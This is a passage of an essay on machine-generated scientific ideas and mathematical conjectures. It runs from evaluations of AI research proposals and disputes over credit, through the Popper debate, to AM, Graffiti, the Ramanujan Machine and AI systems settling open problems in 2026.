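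A novel proposal may still be a bad one. In 2025 the same group randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas to carry out, some from people and some from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. The model's ideas fell much further from their initial scores than the human ones, which erased their lead and on some measures reversed it. Many had seemed novel but proved trivial, impractical or ineffective. This is good evidence against trusting first impressions, including those of other language models, though it applies more to the models of 2024 than to today's.

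Later comparisons were of whole papers, with mixed results. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) had experts score papers written by the team's own system in fields from biology to astrophysics, but the experts knew where the papers came from.

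Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two results from 2026. ScientistTwo, a Google system, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems, and nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers as comparable to accepted ones. Its builders ran that evaluation and chose problems that came with data and an automatic score. In the other study, an agent had six days to work on the same open problems as two human teams, and experts rejected both of its papers. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which ScientistTwo also used for its coding and experiments, so the difference in results may come partly from the problems and partly from the system around the model.

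Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, argue that current systems of this kind appear to lack *taste*, a physicist's sense of which of several explanations that fit the data is most likely to hold elsewhere. Their example is the Lorentz transformations, equations that physicists first introduced simply to fit experimental results. Einstein derived the same equations from a few principles, including that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Both versions make the same predictions, so they would score equally on accuracy, yet only Einstein's opened up a new field. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues say that much of taste comes down to a liking for simple explanations that fit with existing theory, but they think it is the part of science least likely to be learned from text.

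Si's second study supports them, and so does Cang's November 2026 experiment with the hidden peak. Both models in that experiment took about four-fifths of their measurements at whole numbers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured inside 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the nine that lay between whole numbers. The models may have picked up this habit from people, who also like round numbers. Even so, an experienced scientist might well have asked early on what was happening in the large gap in the data.

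But Cang also offers a remedy that needs no intuition, which is to spread the first measurements across the widest gaps and then concentrate on anything surprising. If that rule is most of what the models lacked, this part of taste can be written down and added. Programs already have other parts. FunSearch's preference for short programs led it to symmetrical cap sets, although symmetrical solutions are rare. Swarms of agents chose their own questions and produced work that two researchers in the area thought worth reviewing, and models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Human taste is also less reliable than the argument suggests. When Si's reviewers compared ideas, they agreed only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

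The claim that models lack taste seems too broad. It holds best when neither the data nor the score distinguishes a useful explanation from a merely adequate one, as with Lorentz's and Einstein's theories. No study of these systems has yet tested that case well, because doing so would require waiting to see which explanations led to further discoveries.

### Whose idea was it?

In one demonstration, the co-scientist produced a good hypothesis that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already reached but not published. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria like viruses come to occur in many different species. After years of work, the team had discovered that these pieces make their own virus heads but take tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation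 first after two days.

The result impressed people because the answer was nowhere in print. *New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025, however, that the system had been given a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, which described these pieces of DNA as taking viral tails in order to spread. The paper did not include the missing step, that the tails could come from the viruses of other species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. Much good science, including Torricelli's, works this way, but this step was smaller than the first reports implied, and the question itself suggested it. The magazine also quoted a specialist who said that the drugs proposed for liver fibrosis were already known to act against scarring.

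Robin's result has a similar history. Its makers said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. Ripasudil blocks a group of enzymes called ROCK, and a 2015 paper in *Cell Reports* had already reported that blocking one of them reduced damage in a mouse model of the wet form of the disease. Robin proposed the drug for a different reason, so its proposal was partly new.

Experts find more such cases when they look for sources. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, at the Indian Institute of Science, gave 13 experts 50 machine-written research proposals and told them to assume that the ideas came from existing work. The experts traced 24 per cent of the proposals to work that had been paraphrased or heavily borrowed from without credit. Reviewers who are not looking for a source will often miss it, which casts some doubt on the high novelty scores in Si's first study.

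In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's October report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, as *The New York Times* reported in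 September in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

The dispute matters for Popper's claim as well as for credit. If the agents found the system independently, the Copenhagen team's work confirms that the finding is real, and the case would be one of the better pieces of evidence for discovery by machine. If the model had learned of the system in training, the agents did not discover it, but Anthropic denies this and nobody has shown otherwise. If people steered the search towards the right families of genes, the agents did less than the announcement implied, just as BACON did less when it started from a well-chosen table. A full record of the instructions and intermediate results would probably settle the matter.

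### Popper refuted, or Popper mechanised?

Some people conclude that these systems refute Popper's claim that there is no procedure for discovery, because a mechanical procedure now regularly produces good new conjectures. FunSearch's packing rule is a fair example, since an algorithm wrote it, nobody had proposed it before, and it still performed well on problems larger than any used in the search.

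A Popperian can object that people chose the evaluator, the scope or the hypotheses that went to the laboratory. This weakens the evidence for how often machine ideas are good, particularly in biology, where nobody has published the hit rate of hypotheses that no expert had selected. It does not weaken the cap set or packing rule results, where the evaluator selected the ideas. Another objection starts from Miller's remark that no "cognizable procedure" generates conjectures. Nobody can tell from a language model's numbers why it proposed one idea rather than another, so perhaps it is not a procedure in Miller's sense. But the no-procedure claim is about whether a machine can do the work, even if nobody understands how. If this objection were accepted, no machine discovery could count against Popper.

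One can also draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that these systems mechanise Popper's own account of how knowledge grows. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell developed that account into a theory that all gains in knowledge come from variation and selective retention, and Popper strongly endorsed it. Campbell's example was a paramecium, a single-celled organism that tries one direction after another when it meets an obstacle, then keeps going once it finds a clear path. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) argue that most artificial intelligence algorithms work by proposing variants, measuring them and keeping the better ones, and that this explains their success better than induction does. FunSearch fits this description closely.

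How much this proves depends on what counts as variation. Campbell called variation "blind", which agrees with Popper's comparison of new ideas to mutations. Nielson and Elton drop the word as misleading and require only that variants arise "by any means" and that some selection follows. DENDRAL meets that definition. A machine that inferred its hypotheses from the data exactly as Francis Bacon wanted would also meet it, provided that somebody then tested them, so the theory can hardly count against induction.

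Language models do not fit well once the word "blind" is put back. FunSearch's prompts contain earlier attempts in order of score, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that showing the model two of them worked better than showing it one, so past results shape the next guess as well as eliminating bad ones. In training, the error in each prediction shows which way to shift every number in the model. Nielson and Elton describe this as trying out one set of numbers after another, but a mutation carries no such information about direction. They also admit exceptions. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, calculates its answer directly by counting cases, and one method of fitting a straight line also calculates its answer directly. Neither uses variants or selection. They conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think that variation and selection is the only source of knowledge.

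Campbell's reply to cases of guided guessing was that whatever guides the guesses is itself the product of earlier trial and error. This is partly true of language models in a literal sense, because their training text includes centuries of scientific conjecture and criticism. A model therefore starts with a large stock of other people's surviving guesses. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues make the related point that automation keeps potentially wrong assumptions in science but moves them into the model's estimates of which theories are plausible and into the scoring method, both of which are hard to inspect. The no-derivation claim therefore survives, but the programs' makers no longer know in detail which assumptions they have built in.

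If a machine can get good new conjectures by running something like Popper's cycle of conjecture and refutation, then he was broadly right about how discovery works but wrong that there is no procedure for it. His followers could then keep the cycle, but they could no longer say that its conjectures must come from an "irrational element".

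## Programs that make mathematical conjectures, 1976 to 2026

When a program proposes a drug or a gene's function, someone has to test the proposal by experiment. In mathematics, a computer can often check a conjecture against thousands of cases in a second, and a proof can show that it is true. Conjectures are also easy to produce, and the hard part is picking the few worth having. Hempel observed that the rules of logic yield endless true statements that nobody wants, and arithmetic does too, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. An *interestingness measure* is a rule that scores how much a conjecture is worth pursuing, apart from whether it is true. Anyone who writes a program to make conjectures has to supply such a rule or pick the conjectures by hand.

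### AM and its list of tasks

Douglas Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford, *AM* (1976), described a program that invented mathematical concepts and looked for conjectures about them. His committee included Newell, as well as Buchanan and Feigenbaum from the DENDRAL project. Unlike DENDRAL, which had a spectrum to explain, AM had no target and worked on whichever task currently had the highest score.

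AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and with nothing about numbers or proof. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 headings, most of them blank, including definitions, examples, generalizations and worth. The definitions were short programs in the language Lisp, so AM could run them to test whether something was an example. AM used about 250 heuristic rules to decide how to fill in the blanks and when to create new concepts. One rule was that if very few things satisfy a condition, a looser condition may be more interesting.

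Each suggestion went onto a list of tasks, along with the reasons for it, and each reason had a number. Apart from scaling, the priority of a task was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*).

Each *R* is the rating of one reason, and *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the kind of action, the heading and the concept. Reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 combine to 245, so weak reasons add little to a strong one. AM carried out the top task on its list, which usually added new tasks to the list, and then took the next.

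In the run that Lenat printed, AM reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture as follows:

1. Very few of the pairs it tried were equal, so AM loosened the definition of equality and got "has the same number of members". It built numbers on this relation, and then multiplication and divisors.
2. One rule recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1), 24 with two and 11 with three.
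3. All 11 numbers with three divisors were squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interest score of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. Lenat typed in a name for them, "Primes".
4. AM listed the ways to write 12 as a product (12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3) and looked for patterns that also held for other numbers. It conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.
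5. It did the same with sums, and conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach had proposed essentially this to Leonhard Euler in 1742.

AM printed a warning that the last conjecture, Goldbach's, would be "cute but useless". The warning came from a rule that, because AM had obtained primes from divisors, useful conjectures about primes would involve multiplication or division, to which addition is unrelated. Lenat thought the prediction was correct. It is a reasonable guess about usefulness, but number theorists have cared about Goldbach's conjecture for more than 280 years largely because it connects primes to addition, which seems unrelated to them.

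Lenat counted about 200 new concepts that AM had defined, of which he considered about 130 reasonable to explore and about two dozen significant. Most of the rest were worthless, such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. Once or twice, AM's scores were a better guide than Lenat's own taste. AM kept returning to numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought this was a waste of time until he worked on the numbers himself and found regularities in their prime factors. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

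### Why AM worked and then stalled

Ritchie and Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of impressive work whose techniques remained obscure. Some of the published rules relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" without defining them. Another rule raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned, so typing "Primes" may have steered the program, although Lenat described his runs as unguided. Lenat admitted to some sloppiness and said that the 242 rules listed in his thesis corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large.

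Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, examined AM's step from lists to numbers while rebuilding part of the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The rule behind this step, which AM used only once, replaced every item in a list with the same mark, so that (A B) and (C D) both became (T T). Lenat called these rows of marks "Numbers". Haase considered the objection that this name changes nothing in how the program runs, then raised a more practical one. The rule could recognize only a few fixed kinds of similarity between lists, and it could do nothing further with the rows it produced.

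In his thesis, Lenat credited the program's success to a large body of heuristic rules, which he called "compiled hindsight". Later, in *EURISKO* (1983), he attributed much of it to Lisp instead. Because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, small changes to the code of a good mathematical concept often gave another good one. For example, a Lisp program might count two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the remaining lists are equal. Without the test on the first items, the program also accepts (A B) and (C D), because it now checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is the idea behind number.

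This also explains why AM stalled. As it moved from sets to numbers, it needed new heuristics but had no good way to invent them. Lenat had written the heuristics as large blocks of Lisp code, and the same small changes to those almost always gave useless rules. Lenat and Brown describe the same limit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). Lenat's next program, EURISKO, used a language that split each heuristic into dozens of small parts, so that changing one part usually still gave a meaningful rule. It invented some useful heuristics and did well at designing fleets for a war game, but not at mathematics.

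The later explanation fits some of Lenat's early experiments. When AM took every other task at random from its list, it ran about half as fast. When all concepts began with the same worth, it did noticeably worse but did not collapse. So the scores mattered less than one might expect, although a rule had recommended every task on the list. But removing the concept of equality kept AM from ever reaching numbers. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran enough such experiments to decide between the two explanations.

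In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR judged concepts by measures that a computer can calculate without knowing the subject. For example, it favoured concepts with short definitions and ones that sorted the examples in a way no earlier concept had. HR came up with numbers that are divisible by the number of their divisors, such as 9, which has three, and 12, which has six. Colton called them refactorable numbers, and later learned that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. Colton himself conjectured that up to any point there are at least half as many refactorable numbers as primes, and in 2002 Joshua Zelinsky proved this for all sufficiently large numbers.

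### Graffiti and the sharpest guess

Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s, partly to understand what makes a good conjecture. The program worked mainly on *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. An *invariant* of a graph is a number calculated from it, such as how many points it has or how many steps separate its two most distant points. Graffiti stored some graphs and their invariants, generated inequalities between invariants, and kept the inequalities that held for every stored graph.

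Most such inequalities are dull, and more than half of the code was there to remove them. DeLaVina's *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* describes the filters in the 1980s version. One dropped an inequality if it followed from two others. Another dropped a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also held for a larger class. A third favoured inequalities between quantities of different kinds, judged by a family tree of invariants. The smallest and largest numbers of lines that meet at a point are close together in this tree, so a conjecture comparing them scored low. AM had done the opposite and marked down Goldbach's conjecture because it joined unrelated ideas. AM's rule can be defended because links between related ideas tend to be useful, and Graffiti's because links between unrelated ideas tend to be surprising.

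The filters still left too many conjectures, so Fajtlowicz chose which ones to announce. He said he did not announce more because "I can't estimate their value" and he did not want to circulate trivial truths.

In the 1990s he replaced most of these filters with the simpler Dalmatian heuristic. Larson and Van Cleemput describe it in *Automated Conjecturing I* as two tests. An upper bound on an invariant passes the truth test if it holds for every stored object. It passes the significance test if, for at least one stored object, it is lower than every bound the program already has.

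Suppose the invariant is the *domination number*, the smallest number of points one can choose so that every other point is joined to a chosen one. The program's two stored graphs are a path of four points, whose domination number is 2, and a ring of seven points, whose domination number is 3. The program tries four possible upper limits on the domination number in turn.

| Proposed limit | Path (true value 2) | Ring (true value 3) | Result |
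|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between the most distant points | 3 | 3 | Kept |
| Number of points minus one | 3 | 6 | Dropped, never lower than the first |
| Most lines meeting at a point | 2 | 2 | Dropped, false for the ring |
| Half the number of points | 2 | 3.5 | Kept, lower for the path |

For each graph, one of the two surviving limits gives the exact value, so no further limit can pass the significance test, and the program stops. One of its conjectures, that the domination number is at most the number of steps between the most distant points, is false. If four points are all joined to one another and each has one extra point attached, the most distant points are three steps apart, but the domination number is 4. The other conjecture, half the number of points, gives 4 here, and Øystein Ore proved in 1962 that it holds for every graph without isolated points. Someone would now store the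 new graph and run the program again.

The method therefore alternates between conjecture and refutation, and it can never hold more conjectures than it has stored objects. Larson and Van Cleemput applied their version to the domination number. It first rediscovered a known bound from four examples. After they removed that quantity, it produced three conjectures, two of them already known to be true. The mathematician Ryan Pepper refuted the third with a graph of 24 points. After they added his graph, the program produced 14 more conjectures, and Stephen Hedetniemi, an expert on domination, quickly found counterexamples to four of them. Larson and Van Cleemput also showed how to give the program existing theorems as bounds it must improve on, so that it cannot propose anything those theorems already imply.

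Graffiti's record is the best evidence from before 2020 that mathematicians will work on a program's conjectures. DeLaVina reports that its conjectures inspired about 80 papers, some by Paul Erdős, Fan Chung and László Lovász, and parts of five doctoral theses. Fajtlowicz's list grew to more than 900 conjectures. It is harder to count how many led to papers, because some papers may deal with several conjectures and some conjectures may appear in several papers. Many conjectures were false. Brewster and Dinneen, in *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti*, tested more than 200 on every graph of up to ten points and found counterexamples to several.

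The significance test measures whether a conjecture adds information about the stored examples, not whether a quantity such as the domination number is worth studying. Larson and Van Cleemput searched textbooks for quantities that experts wanted to bound, and concluded that only mathematicians and the users of mathematics can judge what a result is worth. Graffiti could rely on such judgments because graph theorists had already agreed on which invariants matter.

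### Formulas for constants

The Ramanujan Machine avoided the problem of interest in a different way, by sticking to famous numbers. Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues at the Technion in Israel described it in *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine*, published in *Nature* in 2021. It looks for formulas for constants such as π and *e*, many of them *continued fractions*, in which each denominator contains another fraction. One of its finds was

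*e*/(*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …)))).

The pattern on the right continues forever. Stopping after one, two, three and four terms gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845, and the left side is about 3.7844.

One of its two algorithms makes a table of simple expressions containing the constant, such as *e*/(*e* − 2), and another of continued fractions with regular patterns, then looks for entries with matching values. Two tables of a million entries each give 10<sup>12</sup> possible pairs, but the computer doesn't have to compare them all, because it can sort the first table by value and look up each entry of the second. About a hundred pairs might agree to ten digits by chance. The program recalculates the matching pairs to many more digits, and each extra digit removes about nine in ten of the accidental matches. The equations that remain are almost certainly true, but the program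 does not prove them.

Mathematicians soon proved several of the formulas, and according to the 2021 paper these were simple to prove in retrospect. Robert Dougherty-Bliss and Doron Zeilberger wrote a program that conjectured and proved infinite families of such formulas. The number theorist Frank Calegari argued in a 2021 blog post that the formulas the group had publicised were old or followed easily from classical results, such as Gauss's work on continued fractions. George Andrews, an authority on Ramanujan, thought some of the results were remarkable but well short of Ramanujan's.

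The criticism is fair for the simple formulas for *e* and π but weaker for others, including some for Catalan's constant that the group did not know how to prove. There is also an objective reason to want such formulas, because they might help prove that a constant is not a ratio of whole numbers. Roger Apéry proved this in 1978 for the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + … by finding approximations to it that improve unusually fast. In 2024 the Technion group reported that many of its formulas for different constants fit into a single mathematical structure, which also includes Apéry's formula. People noticed the structure, but they needed a large supply of machine-made formulas to see it.

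### Settling what people had asked

Starting in May 2026, AI systems settled several conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. One was Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Seven points can have 12 such pairs if six are the corners of a regular hexagon with sides one unit long and the seventh is its centre. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows hardly faster than *n*, meaning more slowly than *n*<sup>1.01</sup> or *n* raised to any other fixed power above 1. He offered $500 for a solution. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The largest number of pairs therefore exceeds *n* raised to some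 fixed power above 1 for arbitrarily large *n*.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The counterexample also settles every higher dimension, because one can leave the extra variables unchanged, but it does not settle the two-dimensional case. Checking it takes only the algebra needed to work out the determinant and show that two different points land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in his July 2026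 post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two further cases. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line. The model raised the share of these points known to lie on the line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent, but did not prove the hypothesis. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

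These results are far more impressive as mathematics than anything from AM or Graffiti, but people had posed all the problems. Mathematicians already considered them interesting, and some carried prizes. Erdős offered money for solutions to some of his problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. An open problem gives a program the same two things FunSearch got from its makers, a goal chosen by someone else and a way to tell success from failure.

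Answering a question involves posing smaller ones. In its work on the Riemann hypothesis, the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and gave parts of the work to about 60 other agents. Each idea amounts to a guess that some approach will work, and no person had suggested it. But the main problem determines which ideas are interesting, because a minor result is worth having if it helps with the proof. AM had no such goal, so it relied much more on its scores to decide which ideas were interesting.

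Not all mathematicians welcomed the results. In September 2026 more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration calling AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". One reason to agree is that much of an open problem's value comes from attempts to solve it. Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on numbers that fail to factor uniquely came partly from attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem, and it mattered far more than the equation in the theorem. But an answer can also raise questions. Two papers soon appeared that take OpenAI's construction for the fluid equations as given and investigate what it depends on.

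### Birch's test

Bryan Birch, a British number theorist and co-author of one of the Clay problems, proposed a standard for machine discovery that Yang-Hui He and Mikhail Burtsev later formalized. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) lists its three conditions: the AI must make the discovery without human intervention, the discovery must be a concrete mathematical structure, and it must be important enough to lead to new research. Mathematicians have to judge the last condition, and they cannot do so on the day of the discovery. The same condition applies to ordinary conjectures. Erdős's and Keller's turned out to be false, but they were good conjectures by this standard because they kept mathematicians busy for so long.

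In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind, working with mathematicians, trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the geometry around it. The network did much better than chance, and the mathematicians examined which measurements most affected its predictions. This helped them decide which measurements to study, but they formulated the conjecture themselves. They found counterexamples to their first formula and then proved a corrected version.

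The other case concerns elliptic curves, equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x* + 1. For each prime number, one can count a curve's solutions among the remainders after division by that prime, and compare the count with its typical size. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov had been training programs to classify such curves. When they averaged the differences over thousands of similar curves, the averages rose and fell in waves as the primes grew. They named the waves murmurations, after flocks of starlings. Number theorists began studying why the waves occur, and Nina Zubrilina proved that a closely related pattern exists. The discovery therefore meets the conditions of concreteness and importance, but it was not automatic, because people chose the averages and drew the plot.

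Systems built on language models are closer to automatic, but there is much less evidence that anyone wants their conjectures. Das reviews several. In one, language models wrote 792 conjectures about a type of algebraic structure called a soluble group, along with code to test them. Only about 420 were distinct, and 40 of those survived the tests. Another, LeanConjecturer, generated more than 12,000 candidate statements from 40 files in the mathematical library of the proof checker Lean. About 3,700 were valid and counted as non-trivial because Lean's automatic proof routines could not prove them. This test removes statements that a machine can easily prove, but a long and pointless statement can still pass it. Das judges that the conjectures from such systems often reduce to known problems and have little potential to start new research.

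Das proposes that HypothesiX, a system that combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with other software, comes nearer to passing. It produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. One prompt was for an inequality between the number of primes and the number of *twin primes*, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, and included the words "Something simple yet non-trivial". In response, the system defined a new quantity, *B*, using a number *Q* that is a product of different primes, including 2 and 3. The primes up to *x* are sorted by their remainders after division by *Q*. For each remainder *r* where neither *r* nor *r* + 2 shares a factor with *Q*, the number of primes with remainder *r* is compared with the number with remainder *r* + 2. *B* is the sum of the smaller counts.

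If *Q* is 6, the only such remainder is 5, and its partner is 1. Up to 20, the primes 5, 11 and 17 leave remainder 5, and 7, 13 and 19 leave remainder 1, so *B* is 3. The conjecture is that there are at most *B* + 2 twin pairs up to *x*, for any permitted *Q* and any *x* of at least 7. There are four twin pairs up to 20, and the limit is five.

The conjecture is false, though Das checked it for *Q* = 30 and *Q* = 210 up to a million and wrote that current methods could not prove it. It fails when *Q* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, or 2,310, and *x* is 13. There are three twin pairs up to 13, which are 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide *Q* is 13, so no remainder and its partner can both have primes. *B* is therefore 0, and the limit is two. Das also proved a weaker version with a constant that depends on *Q*, but it adds little to the fact that every twin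 pair needs a prime of each kind.

This example shows how hard it is to judge whether a conjecture is interesting, even when it is easy to check. The definition may be new, and Das argues that it could lead to a new method for studying primes. But a person chose the topic and picked this response for analysis, and the claim that seemed beyond current methods fails at 13. To reduce the dependence on human judges, Das suggests an automatic score for non-triviality. A program turns the text of a conjecture into a list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from those of a group of well-known conjectures, allowing for how widely the group is spread. The score compares a new conjecture with ones that mathematicians already value, but under Birch's last condition they show whether they value the new one by working on it.
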